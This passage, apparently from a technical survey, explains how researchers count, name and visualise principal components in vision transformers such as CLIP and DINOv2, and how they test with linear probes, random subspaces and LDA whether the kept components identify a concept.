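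The MLPs have no such bottleneck. In the last layer, the MLP's contribution needs 474 components in OpenCLIP and 917 in DINOv2.

Basile and colleagues conclude from the widening gap between the two estimates that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces. Curvature would produce such a gap, but so could directions with very little variance. Even when PCA has to count these directions, they may hardly affect the distances between close neighbours, which are all that TwoNN uses. In BLIP's first layer, TwoNN gives a higher number than PCA, although points can't have more intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains them. The PCA count leaves out 1 per cent of the variance, which can still affect the distances between neighbours.

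### Naming a head's directions with text

A component count doesn't reveal what a head responds to. TextSpan, the method that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces principal components with directions that come from written descriptions. It starts from a pool of sentences generated by ChatGPT, such as "A photo with the letter V", which CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors. The method then works as follows:

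1. It projects the text vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span.
2. It computes the dot product of every text vector with every output and selects the text whose dot products vary most across images.
3. It removes the selected direction from all the outputs and all the remaining text vectors.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has the desired number of texts.

Because TextSpan must choose its directions from the pool while PCA can choose any direction, a given number of texts can never explain more variance than the same number of principal components. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another. The first principal component explains 80 per cent of the variance. If the closest text vector is 30° away from it, that text explains 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.25 out of 5, or 65 per cent.

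In the last four layers of the Large model, many heads had descriptions that shared a theme. The top five descriptions for one head were all letters of the alphabet. Other heads had descriptions of colours, shapes, numbers of objects, or places such as Arizona and Cyprus. These themes describe what varies most in a head's output for the ImageNet images. A head with a "colour" theme may also carry other information in the rest of its 64 directions.

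### Does the first component account for the theme?

Basile and colleagues tested whether a head's theme comes from its first principal component. For each of the 64 heads in those four layers, they selected five descriptions that best reconstruct the first component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. They measured how many standard deviations the similarity between the two sets was from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool of descriptions.

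The head for letters had the highest score, 4.9, and both methods returned only letters for it. A head that TextSpan linked to scenery scored 0.02. Of the 64 heads, 14 scored above 2 and 29 below 1. Seven heads scored above 2 when the second component was used instead of the first. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures almost all of the theme in some heads, while in others the theme is spread across several components.

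The score may overstate the agreement because it ignores sign, so unusually dissimilar descriptions would also score high. Even where the first component matches the theme, it typically explains only about a tenth of the head's variance, so five descriptions can summarise that component well without describing most of what the head adds to the output.

Which component represents a theme also depends on the token. For the letter head's contributions to patch tokens, the first component matched descriptions of landscapes and patterns, and letters appeared only in the second.

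### Comparing components across datasets

To see whether a head keeps its directions when the images change, Basile and colleagues defined a spectral similarity between two sets of principal components. It pairs the two components with the highest cosine, sets them aside, pairs the best match among the rest, and so on. Each cosine is multiplied by the weights of both components, for example their singular values, which gives $s_n$ for the $n$th pair. The similarity is

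$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}}$$

where $w_n$ and $w'_n$ are the weights in the two sets. Suppose each set has components with weights 3 and 1. If the strong components coincide and the weak ones are perpendicular, the similarity is 9/√82, or about 0.99. If only the weak ones coincide, it is about 0.11.

Because the measure pairs individual components, it can miss a shared subspace. If two equally strong components span the same plane in both datasets, but one dataset's pair is rotated by 45° relative to the other's, the similarity is 0.71 even though the principal angles between the planes are zero.

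Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other image datasets. Heads in the first layers had nearly the same components on every dataset. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset still had components similar to their ImageNet ones. One was a head for numbers, whose ImageNet components resembled those on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers. In late layers, then, a leading component on one dataset may not be a leading component on another.

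### Rescaling the components

The ResiDual method gives every principal component a learned weight. It subtracts the mean from each head's or MLP's contribution, multiplies each component by its weight and adds up the contributions. Basile and colleagues took the components from ImageNet and trained the weights on labelled images from ten datasets, keeping the text vectors for the class names fixed. The table gives the average accuracy.

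| Model | Original | All components of heads and MLPs | Heads only, components for 90% of variance | Components of the final output | Linear map of the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 86% | 74% | 86% |
| CLIP | 69% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP | 70% | 92% | 91% | 84% | 91% |

The version restricted to heads has about 13,200 weights in OpenCLIP, or about 34 components for each of the model's 384 heads. The same calculation gives 36 for CLIP and 22 for BLIP. So between a third and just over half of each head's 64 directions were enough for classification to come within two percentage points of the full version. The 90 per cent threshold determined these numbers, and a smaller set might have done as well. The learned weights may also make up for some of what the discarded components contained.

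Much of the improvement over the original models comes from training on labels, since a trained linear map of the output improves accuracy almost as much, although it needs 590,000 weights in OpenCLIP. House numbers are an exception, with OpenCLIP's accuracy rising from 41 to 86 per cent with ResiDual but only to 75 per cent with the linear map. Basile and colleagues suggest that the output lacks some of the information needed for this task. Summing the heads' outputs can cause such a loss. If one head adds a vector for "7" and another adds its opposite, the two cancel and can't be recovered from the sum.

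### One direction per neuron

Each of the thousands of neurons in the MLPs adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to a token. The MLPs have little direct effect on CLIP's output, but later attention heads can pass their results on. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured each neuron's effect on the output through these heads. They found that the effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images and that a single direction could approximate it.

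This count is low compared with what the architecture allows. Each later head turns the neuron's vector into a different fixed vector and scales it by an amount that depends on the image, so with 64 later heads, the neuron's effect could vary in up to 64 directions.

However, when Gandelsman and colleagues described these directions with text, a single neuron often corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. We therefore can't learn how many directions represent "ship" by counting one neuron's directions, and "ship" may also depend on many other neurons.

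### Decomposing the weights instead

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduced SITH, which finds a head's directions from its weights without running any images through the network. It applies singular value decomposition to the product of the head's two matrices:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term pairs an input direction $u_i$ with an output direction $v_i$. If the averaged token has a component of 1 along $u_i$, the head adds a vector of length $\sigma_i$ along $v_i$. Gentile and colleagues analysed all 64 pairs in each head of the last four layers of OpenCLIP, 4,096 in total.

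To name an output direction, they move it into the space that images share with text and approximate it by a sum of a few concept vectors with positive coefficients. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with more than 1.3 million entries. At each step, the algorithm scores every concept by its similarity to the part of the direction that remains unexplained, plus a multiple of its average similarity to the concepts already chosen. The second term favours related concepts, such as several shades of red. (The naming step isn't entirely free of image data, because it subtracts the average vector of a large image collection.)

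In one last-layer head, the first five pairs all concerned colours. The first had a yellowish input direction and a red output direction, and the second had orange and purple ones. TextSpan would assign one theme to the whole head, whereas SITH separates the colours. Each name describes only one end of an axis. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so the opposite end is an equally valid output direction, and naming it with positive coefficients would produce different names.

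Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how well the concepts naming each direction fitted together, and they measured accuracy by the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction. Picking the most similar concepts gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. A standard algorithm without the coherence term gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists, and their algorithm fell in between. No method reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts, but replacing the last layer's output directions with their reconstructions had a negligible effect on classification. In another test, a model rated how well each description matched the images closest to that direction, and SITH scored higher than TextSpan.

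They also edited the weights to better classify birds in images whose backgrounds don't match the birds' habitats. They used a language model to pick out the directions related to backgrounds or locations, then set the corresponding $\sigma_i$ to zero. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions gave 45.1 per cent, and removing entire heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0. Strengthening directions relevant to a task gave much smaller gains, of 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, on three other datasets.

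### Counts from images and counts from weights

The two kinds of decomposition can rank the same directions differently. If $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of the tokens, the variance of a head's output along $v_i$ is

$$\sigma_i^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\bar x \cdot u_i)$$

The weights determine the first factor and the images determine the second. Suppose a head has two singular values, 3 and 1. The first pair of singular vectors accounts for 9/10 of the total squared strength in the weights. If the images vary independently along $u_1$ and $u_2$, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the output variances are 0.09 and 1. PCA on the outputs then ranks the second direction first, with 92 per cent of the variance.

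A count based on outputs therefore depends on the images. In Basile and colleagues' measurements, the first-layer heads of OpenCLIP needed 33 components on ImageNet and 34 on photographs of scenes, but only 8 on handwritten digits. Digits on a plain background vary in fewer ways, so the heads' outputs leave many of the available directions unused. In the last layer the count changed much less, from 60 on ImageNet to 56 on digits.

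The weights contain the same 64 directions for any set of images, including some that the images may hardly ever use. Gentile and colleagues note that an output direction's contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how well the tokens align with its input direction. A rarely used direction can matter despite its low variance. For example, a direction that identifies ships might shift the output by 1 on 2 per cent of images and by 0 on the rest, giving it a variance of only about 0.02.

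### A concept spread over many heads

The number of directions a concept needs in one head does not limit how many it needs in the whole network. Suppose one head adds $\cos\theta$ along one direction and another adds $\sin\theta$ along a perpendicular one, where $\theta$ is the direction of the light. Each head uses one component for the light, but their sum traces a circle and needs two. The whole network can also need fewer directions than the counts from separate heads add up to. If 20 heads each add a different vector multiplied by the size of the object, the counts add up to 20, but the heads' combined output moves along a single line because the 20 vectors sum to one vector.

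Reading digits appears to involve many heads. For each dataset, Basile and colleagues selected the 5 per cent of heads (19 of OpenCLIP's 384) whose contributions best matched the output along the directions of the class names. Using only these heads gave an average accuracy of 73 per cent over ten datasets, compared with 70 per cent for the full model and 33 per cent for 19 random heads. They report that the set for handwritten digits shared 12 heads with the set for house numbers but only one with the set for satellite images.

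Nineteen heads are a small part of the network, but together they could have up to 19 × 64 = 1,216 directions, more than the 768 coordinates of OpenCLIP's output. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that a few directions are enough to read digits.

The head counts also cover everything that varies in the images, not just one concept. To isolate a concept within a head, a researcher could compute concept factors from the head's contributions and run PCA on them. Repeating this for the sum of all the heads' contributions would show whether the heads share directions for the concept or each add new ones.

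## Inspecting the components by eye

To find out what the components represent, researchers visualize them, most often with maps that colour each patch of an image according to its scores on three components. A patch's score is how far its activation lies along a component. These maps often suggest what a component encodes, but they can make three components look sufficient when they aren't.

### How to make a colour map

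The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the patch tokens from several related images, such as three photographs of horses, in one matrix.
2. Run PCA and discard the patches whose score on the first component falls below a threshold. This usually removes the background.
3. Run PCA again on the remaining patches.
4. Use each patch's scores on the first three new components as its amounts of red, green and blue, and put the colours back in the image grid.

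Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, write the procedure out in formulas. They keep a token $z$ if $u_0 \cdot z \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $u_0$ is the first component of the first PCA. The token's colour is then

$$(r, g, b) = (u_1 \cdot z,\; u_2 \cdot z,\; u_3 \cdot z)$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the first three components of the second PCA.

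The second step works when the contrast between object and background is the largest source of variance. Once the background is removed, that contrast no longer takes up a component, and the new components describe how the object's patches differ from one another.

The threshold also matters, because a fixed value such as ½ keeps more or fewer patches depending on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) instead uses the median score, which always keeps half of the patches, whether the objects fill a tenth or nine tenths of the images.

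### Object parts in DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3

Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) made an earlier version of these maps in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*. They ran a single PCA on 18 images of animal faces, using the keys from the attention layers instead of the tokens. They showed the first component by itself and the second to fourth as red, green and blue. In the early layers of DINO, the colours mostly followed each patch's position in the image. In the deep layers, they separated the dog from the background. The maps from a model trained on labelled images were noisier.

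Amir and colleagues also arranged the keys from 50 animal photographs in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. DINO's keys grouped by body part across five kinds of animal, while the keys from the model trained on labels grouped mainly by animal. Since t-SNE can bend and stretch the space, this plot doesn't show how many principal components it takes to represent the parts.

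For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues removed the background, then ran a second PCA on three images of the same category. Corresponding parts received matching colours despite changes in pose and style, although the model was not trained to find parts. Siméoni and colleagues mapped three components of DINOv3's patch features to colours and found the maps sharper and less noisy than those of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2.

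They backed up this impression with linear classifiers that label every patch. On a collection of varied scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 55.9 per cent for DINOv3, 49.5 for DINOv2 and 42.7 for SigLIP 2. But the classifiers used all the coordinates, so these scores support the ranking of the models but don't show that three components are enough to recognise the regions.

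The DINOv2 maps are good evidence that parts account for much of the variation within a category and that the same directions represent them in different images. They don't show that each part has its own component, or that three components capture the parts fully. Suppose an object has seven parts whose average activations are equally far apart. These averages span six dimensions with equal variance, so three components explain only half of the variance, even though the seven parts can still receive seven different colours.

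A map without clear parts is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer trained on labels produced much less structured maps than CRATE did, a transformer they built to compress tokens into low-dimensional subspaces. The standard model may lack information about parts, or may hold it in components that the map doesn't show.

### Ranking images along a component

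Another way to inspect a component is to sort images or patches by their scores on it and look at both ends of the list. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair) similarly shows the training patches closest to the centre of each cluster of activations.

The ends of the list can make a component look more consistent than it is. Suppose the score is 0.8 times an object's size plus 0.6 times its brightness, where the two properties are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their means. Images with a score of 3.5 have an average size of 2.8 and an average brightness of 2.1, so nearly all of them show large, bright objects. At a score of 0.5, the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, and individual images vary widely around them. A viewer who sees only the top images can't tell whether the component encodes size,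 brightness or both. Including images from evenly spaced points along the whole list gives a more typical picture.

Rendered images allow a stricter check, because the researcher can compare the ranking with a known property. Fel and colleagues did this for lighting in *Structuring Sparsity* and report that the coordinates inside one DINOv3 block order patches by how brightly they were lit.

### Maps with a growing number of components

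If three components don't show enough, a researcher can add more and see whether the map changes. Boubekki and colleagues tried this on a portrait with flowers, using the last layer of a small DINOv2 model. They mapped the image by assigning each patch to the component on which its score had the largest absolute value. With three components, the map showed parts of the main objects. It barely changed beyond six components. The map isolated the face but never separated the hair from the flowers.

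Boubekki and colleagues compared this with k-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres. Three clusters were enough to separate the hair from the flowers, and ten also separated the upper flowers from the lower ones. They conclude that k-means describes a scene more flexibly and accurately than PCA.

The result is weaker evidence of how many directions are needed, because the assignment rule favours high-variance components. If one component has a standard deviation of 3 and another of 0.5, and their scores are independent and bell-shaped, the second has the larger absolute value for only about one patch in ten. The map can therefore stop changing even if later components contain useful information. The rule also ignores sign, so it gives patches at opposite ends of a component the same label.

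The k-means result shows that two directions can separate the hair from the flowers in this image. K-means assigns each patch to the nearest of three centres, and this depends only on the patch's position in the plane through those centres. The two directions that span this plane needn't be the first two principal components.

A fairer test would cluster the patches by their scores on the first $k$ components, increase $k$, and record how many patches change cluster. *vividRGB* (2026) clusters DINOv3 patches this way, but only for $k = 16$, a fixed setting not derived from a variance threshold. It forms six clusters and displays only three components as colours.

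### Pictures of a block

Block-sparse featurizers learn a group of directions, or block, for each concept, which makes it possible to map the concept in two ways. Fel and colleagues show where the concept is present by drawing the length of the block's coordinate vector as a heatmap. They show how it varies by turning the first three principal components of the block's contributions into colours. In a photograph of a rabbit, one block covers the face, and the nose and eyes have different colours. A single direction of a sparse autoencoder provides only the heatmap.

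If a block has three directions, the colours can represent all the variation inside it, whereas a map of whole activations leaves out every component after the third. A difference in colour may still reflect either what is present or how strongly it is present. For example, contributions with coordinates (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) differ only in strength, but they get different colours. Dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) for both, so they get the same colour.

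Fel and colleagues also generated images for points along a path through the block that covers cabbages and cauliflowers. For each point, an algorithm adjusted an image until its activation approached the target. The images changed smoothly from one vegetable to the other. Some smoothness is expected because neighbouring targets are similar, so the real patches they show from the same regions of the block are a useful check.

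In a related experiment on the image generator SDXL, a flexible grid was laid over the points of a block and an image was generated at each crossing. Neighbouring images of hats, men or cups of coffee looked alike, but neither axis of the grid had a clear meaning. So a concept can vary in an orderly way without splitting into properties people can name.

### Decoding a truncated embedding

Colour maps need a grid of patches, so they don't work for a single vector that represents a whole image. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) turned such vectors back into pictures in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper that introduced DALL-E 2. They trained a decoder network to generate an image from its CLIP embedding by starting from random noise and gradually removing it.

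To see what the components encode, the researchers projected the embeddings of a few images onto the first 20, 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 320 principal components and decoded each result. The early components determined what kinds of objects appeared, and later ones their shapes and exact form. In one scene, the pictures decoded from the fewest components contained food and perhaps a container, while those decoded from more components contained tomatoes and a bottle.

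The embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, and 319 components reproduced them with an average squared error below 1 per cent. Ramesh and colleagues trained this version of CLIP with a method called SAM, which greatly reduced the rank of its embeddings, so other versions may need more components. The series also does not show how many components "food" needs, because it starts at 20 components, which encode whatever varies most across all images.

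The decoder can also add details that the embedding lacks. During training, Ramesh and colleagues randomly set the embedding to zero (or to a fixed learned vector) 10 per cent of the time, so the decoder learned to produce plausible images without information from CLIP. If a truncated embedding conveys "bottle" but not the bottle's shape, the decoder will still draw a bottle with a definite shape.

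Ramesh and colleagues describe a way to detect such additions by decoding the same embedding several times with different random noise. Properties that the embedding contains should stay the same, and the rest should change. However, they used the same random seed for the whole series of truncated embeddings. This makes the pictures easier to compare, but a detail that comes from the noise can appear in all of them.

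Repeating each picture with several seeds would solve this problem. A detail that appears with every seed, such as a plate under food, might still come from the decoder's training. Decoding the average embedding, with no components added, would show what the decoder draws by default. The researcher should also leave out the caption, an optional second input to this decoder, because it could supply information that the components lack.

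A successful decoding doesn't show that CLIP uses the decoded information in its predictions. Ramesh and colleagues also decoded the embedding of an image of an apple labelled "iPod", an example from earlier research on fooling CLIP. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 per cent and the apple's variety, Granny Smith, 0.02 per cent. The decoder still produced images of apples and never an iPod.

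### How pictures mislead

A colour map shows three components because screens have three colour channels, and it doesn't show how much variance the other components hold. The simplest fix is to print each component's explained variance beside the map. A second map of components four to six would show whether clear structure remains.

Rescaling also hides the differences between the three components. *SINDER* (2024) follows a common procedure of stretching each component separately to the full range of 0 to 255. In the ruler-shaped cloud, whose variances are 9, 0.9 and 0.1, this would make the thickness look as important as the length. If all three components shared one scale and the length filled the full range, the thickness would fill only about 27 of the 255 steps.

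Outliers have the opposite effect. If ordinary patches score between −1 and 1 and one outlier scores 10, the ordinary patches span less than a fifth of the colour range. A researcher can avoid both problems by using the same scale for every component and image, with limits that exclude the most extreme 1 per cent of scores at each end.

Fitting a separate PCA to each image changes what the colours mean from one image to the next. In *DINO-Tok* (2025), coordinate 755 of DINO's features dominated the PCA of a photograph containing a ruler, but coordinate 616 dominated in a crop around an eye and coordinate 219 in a crop of a finger. Coordinate 755 still dominated in crops that included the ruler and enough of its surroundings. Maps can be compared fairly only if they share the same mean and components, which *vividRGB* estimates from all versions of an image together. *You Only Look at One*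 (2023), a method for finding an object's pose, computes the components from reference views only and applies them to the new image.

The signs of the components are arbitrary, because if $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$. A rule that keeps patches with positive scores may therefore keep the background. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) solves this by choosing the side that better matches the model's attention map.

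Three components can be assigned to the three colour channels in six ways, and each component can have either sign, so the same map has 8 × 6 = 48 versions. Siméoni and colleagues tried them all and published the most visually compelling one. The versions contain the same information, but some make the boundaries easier to see. Fixing the signs and colour order before looking at any maps would prevent the choice from favouring one model.

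Regions in a map can also look meaningful because the photograph has clear regions. Boubekki and colleagues measured how often a region of their k-means maps matched a labelled object, choosing the best-fitting region each time. The rate was 68.7 per cent for a small vision transformer trained on labelled images and 45.2 per cent for an untrained one. A standard method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, without any network, reached 43.1 per cent. Colour maps should therefore appear next to maps from an untrained network.

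Researchers tend to publish their clearest examples. They can avoid this by drawing the images at random, and they can test their interpretation of a component with people who don't know which component they are judging. For example, a rater could see four images from one end of a component and one from elsewhere, and try to pick the odd one out. A rater who guessed would be right 20 per cent of the time, and would get 16 or more of 50 trials right only about 3 per cent of the time. Raters should also judge images ranked along random directions, since images at one end of a random direction may share visible properties too.

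## Testing whether the kept components identify the concept

Viewers have to judge colour maps by eye, but a probe can be scored by how often it correctly identifies the concept from the kept components of new images. Repeating the test with more and more components shows how many it takes to identify the concept.

### Accuracy against the number of components

A linear probe computes one score for each value of the concept, $s = Wx + b$, and picks the value with the highest score. The network's own weights stay fixed. The test has six steps:

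1. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-copies (such as frames from one video) in the same set.
2. Compute the mean and the principal components from the training images only.
3. Subtract this mean from the activations in all three sets and project them onto the first $k$ components.
4. Train the probe on the projected training images. Use the validation images to set its regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting.
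5. Measure accuracy on the test images and plot it for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
6. Repeat the last two steps with the full activations and with random subspaces of $k$ dimensions.

In a test on raw pixels, *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) computes the components from only the training examples of each trial. If the test images were included, the components would partly fit the images used to evaluate them.

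The scale of the projected activations also affects the probe. A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight ten times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026) therefore rescaled every projected coordinate to unit variance before training their classifiers.

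The shape of the curve depends on how finely the probe must distinguish the values. *LiteEmbed* (2026) analysed CLIP embeddings of 75 classes from five groups: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. Along the first component, classes from different groups were on average five times as far apart as classes from the same group. A probe may therefore be able to tell dogs from buildings largely by the first component, but it needs later components to tell two breeds apart.

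### Random subspaces of the same size

High accuracy with $k$ principal components is weak evidence that they identify the concept if $k$ random directions would do as well. Suppose two classes lie 10 standard deviations apart in 768 dimensions, with equal scatter in every direction. A random 77-dimensional subspace keeps about a tenth of the squared distance between them, which leaves them 3.2 standard deviations apart, enough for a probe to reach about 94 per cent accuracy. A researcher who got 94 per cent from 77 principal components, without testing random subspaces of the same size, might wrongly conclude that PCA had found the concept.

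Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, showed that real networks behave somewhat like this. They trained linear probes on randomly chosen coordinates of the last layer before the classifier, drawing five random sets of each size. In a small vision transformer with 384 coordinates, about 77 random coordinates were enough to keep 90 per cent of the accuracy they got with all 384 on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, took about 115. A hundred classes of small photographs and 102 kinds of flowers each took about 192.

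Nanda and colleagues also compared random coordinates with principal components in ResNet-50. The two accuracy curves nearly coincided once $k$ was large enough. Principal components can therefore have a clear advantage only at small $k$, which is the range relevant to claims about a few directions.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) includes such a comparison for DINOv2. A robot controller received one demonstration of each new task and features from the Small model, reduced separately for each camera. The table gives the controller's success rates on three groups of tasks.

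| Directions per camera | Object | Spatial | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 principal components | 71.8% | 41.6% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| 32 principal components | 67.3% | 41.3% | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| 64 principal components | 70.2% | 42.2% | 75.6% | 62.7% |
| 64 random directions | 53.6% | 38.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |

Sixteen principal components did better than 64 random directions, so which directions the controller received mattered more than how many. The advantage was about 18 percentage points for the Object tasks but under 3 for the Spatial ones. A robot needs several kinds of information at once, so these results don't show how many components a single concept needs.

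The choice of classifier can affect the comparison too. *No Train, all Gain* (2024) classified flower photographs by their nearest neighbours, using features from a Base-sized vision transformer. All three kinds of random projection lowered accuracy compared with the original features, while PCA raised it. Unlike a trained probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on distances between activations and can't give extra weight to a useful direction.

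### Where to stop and how to report uncertainty

A sensible rule is to choose the smallest $k$ that comes close enough to the accuracy of the full activation. Because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes, the researcher can measure the share of the improvement over chance that the components keep:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with } k \text{ components} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with all coordinates} - \text{chance}}$$

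With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10 per cent. If accuracy is 90 per cent with the full activation and 86 per cent with 16 components, those components keep 76/80, or 95 per cent, of the improvement over chance. The researcher should fix the required share in advance and choose $k$ on the validation images, because choosing it on the test images would favour a value that happened to do well there.

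The curve can flatten before the component that carries the concept has entered, so a flat stretch isn't a reason to stop early. Accuracy can also fall as components are added. *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces* (2024) found that accuracy on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, fell when the classifiers received too many components, and suggests that the last ones mostly carry noise. A probe on all the coordinates can therefore score lower than a probe on fewer.

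Part of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test images. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 1,000 independent images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 88 to 92. Testing two probes on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If one probe alone is right on 25 of the 1,000 images and the other alone on 15, the difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of about 0.6, which is too small to show which probe is better.

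The results also vary with the choice of training images and random subspaces. To measure this variation, the researcher can draw new training sets, recompute the components and the whole curve for each, and use several random subspaces for every $k$. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), which also compares projections of equal size, reports the mean of five trials. Reporting the range as well would show whether a one-component difference between two concepts is larger than the variation between runs.

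### When variance points to the wrong axis

In the ruler-shaped cloud, the components with the most variance held no information about the light. A two-dimensional example shows how this affects an accuracy curve. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along a nuisance axis, such as background brightness. The concept has two equally common classes, centred at −0.5 and +0.5 on a perpendicular axis, with a variance of 0.01 within each class. Background brightness and class are unrelated.

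The variance along the concept axis is 0.5² + 0.01 = 0.26, so the total is 9.26. The first principal component is the nuisance axis and explains 97 per cent of the variance. Both classes have the same distribution along it, so a probe on this component is right half the time.

The second component explains the remaining 3 per cent. Along it, each class centre lies 0.5 from the boundary at zero and the standard deviation within a class is 0.1, so an activation is misclassified only if it falls more than five standard deviations from its class centre, towards the boundary. If the activations in each class are normally distributed, that happens about three times in 10 million. Accuracy therefore rises from 50 per cent at $k = 1$ to almost 100 per cent at $k = 2$, although a rule that keeps 95 per cent of the variance would have kept only the first component.

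If 30 nuisance axes each had more variance than the concept, the curve would stay at chance until the thirty-first component, even though one direction would be enough to represent the concept.

The components that explain the most variance sometimes also carry the class information. In three convolutional networks, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) kept the 14 to 16 components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. One likely reason is neural collapse. Nanda and colleagues explain that last-layer activations tend to gather around one point per training class, which leaves little variance within classes. Neural collapse gives no reason to expect such clustering in DINOv2, which learned without class labels, or by the direction of the light, even in a model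 trained on object classes.

### Class averages and linear discriminant analysis

With labels, the researcher can look for the concept's axis directly by running PCA on the class averages, which is the method Uselis and colleagues used. In the example, the averages are (0, −0.5) and (0, +0.5), where the first coordinate is the nuisance and the second is the concept. They differ only along the concept axis, so PCA returns that axis as its single component.

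This works exactly only when the background cancels. With 100 random images per class, the difference between the two averages is typically off by $\sqrt{9/100 + 9/100} \approx 0.42$ along the nuisance axis, compared with a true difference of 1 along the concept axis. This error tilts the component by about 23°, and projecting onto it brings in so much background variation that a probe is right only about 65 per cent of the time. With 10,000 images per class, the tilt shrinks to about 2° and accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent.

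Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also compares the class averages but takes the scatter within classes into account. It uses two matrices:

$$S_B = \sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top, \qquad S_W = \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ their average activation and $\mu$ the overall mean. $S_B$ measures the spread between classes and $S_W$ the spread within them. LDA takes the leading eigenvectors of $S_W^{-1}S_B$, which are the directions with the most spread between classes relative to the spread within them.

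In the example, this ratio is 0/9 = 0 along the nuisance axis and 0.25/0.01 = 25 along the concept axis, so LDA picks the concept axis. LDA still works with 100 images per class. For two classes, its direction is $S_W^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$, which divides the error of 0.42 along the nuisance axis by 9 and the true difference of 1 along the concept axis by 0.01, so the tilt almost disappears.

Like PCA on averages, LDA gives at most $C - 1$ directions for $C$ classes. A linear probe has a similar limit, since its decisions depend only on differences between its $C$ scores, which involve at most $C - 1$ directions of the activation. If a linear probe can separate two classes, one direction must be enough. We therefore learn little about a two-valued concept from finding that a single LDA direction identifies it. We learn more if one direction identifies ten values, or if the first few principal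 components, chosen without labels, identify two.

Kumar and colleagues compared LDA, PCA and other reduction methods on six networks, including DINOv2 Small and a Base vision transformer trained on labels. They used the class token from the transformers and trained the same type of classifier on every reduced set. LDA kept 99 directions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 199 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the LDA directions were more accurate than those trained on the full activations in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 4.5 percentage points. For DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, reducing 384 dimensions to 99 raised accuracy by 1.65 points.

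For 200 species of birds, by contrast, the full activations did better than every reduction on all six networks, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. Kumar and colleagues argue that directions separating the class averages miss subtle differences between similar species. This can't be the whole explanation. If the activations for each species followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, LDA's directions would keep everything needed for the best possible classification, however close the averages were.

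The cause may also be that the clouds differ in shape, or that 30 training images per species are too few to estimate $S_W$ accurately. A shortage of images seems most plausible for ResNet-50, where $S_W$ covers 2,048 coordinates and was estimated from about 6,000 images. But the full activations also performed better with DINOv2, which has 384 coordinates, and they outperformed a regularised version of LDA designed for small samples. So even 199 directions chosen with labels can lose useful information about concepts as fine as a bird species.

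### The completeness score

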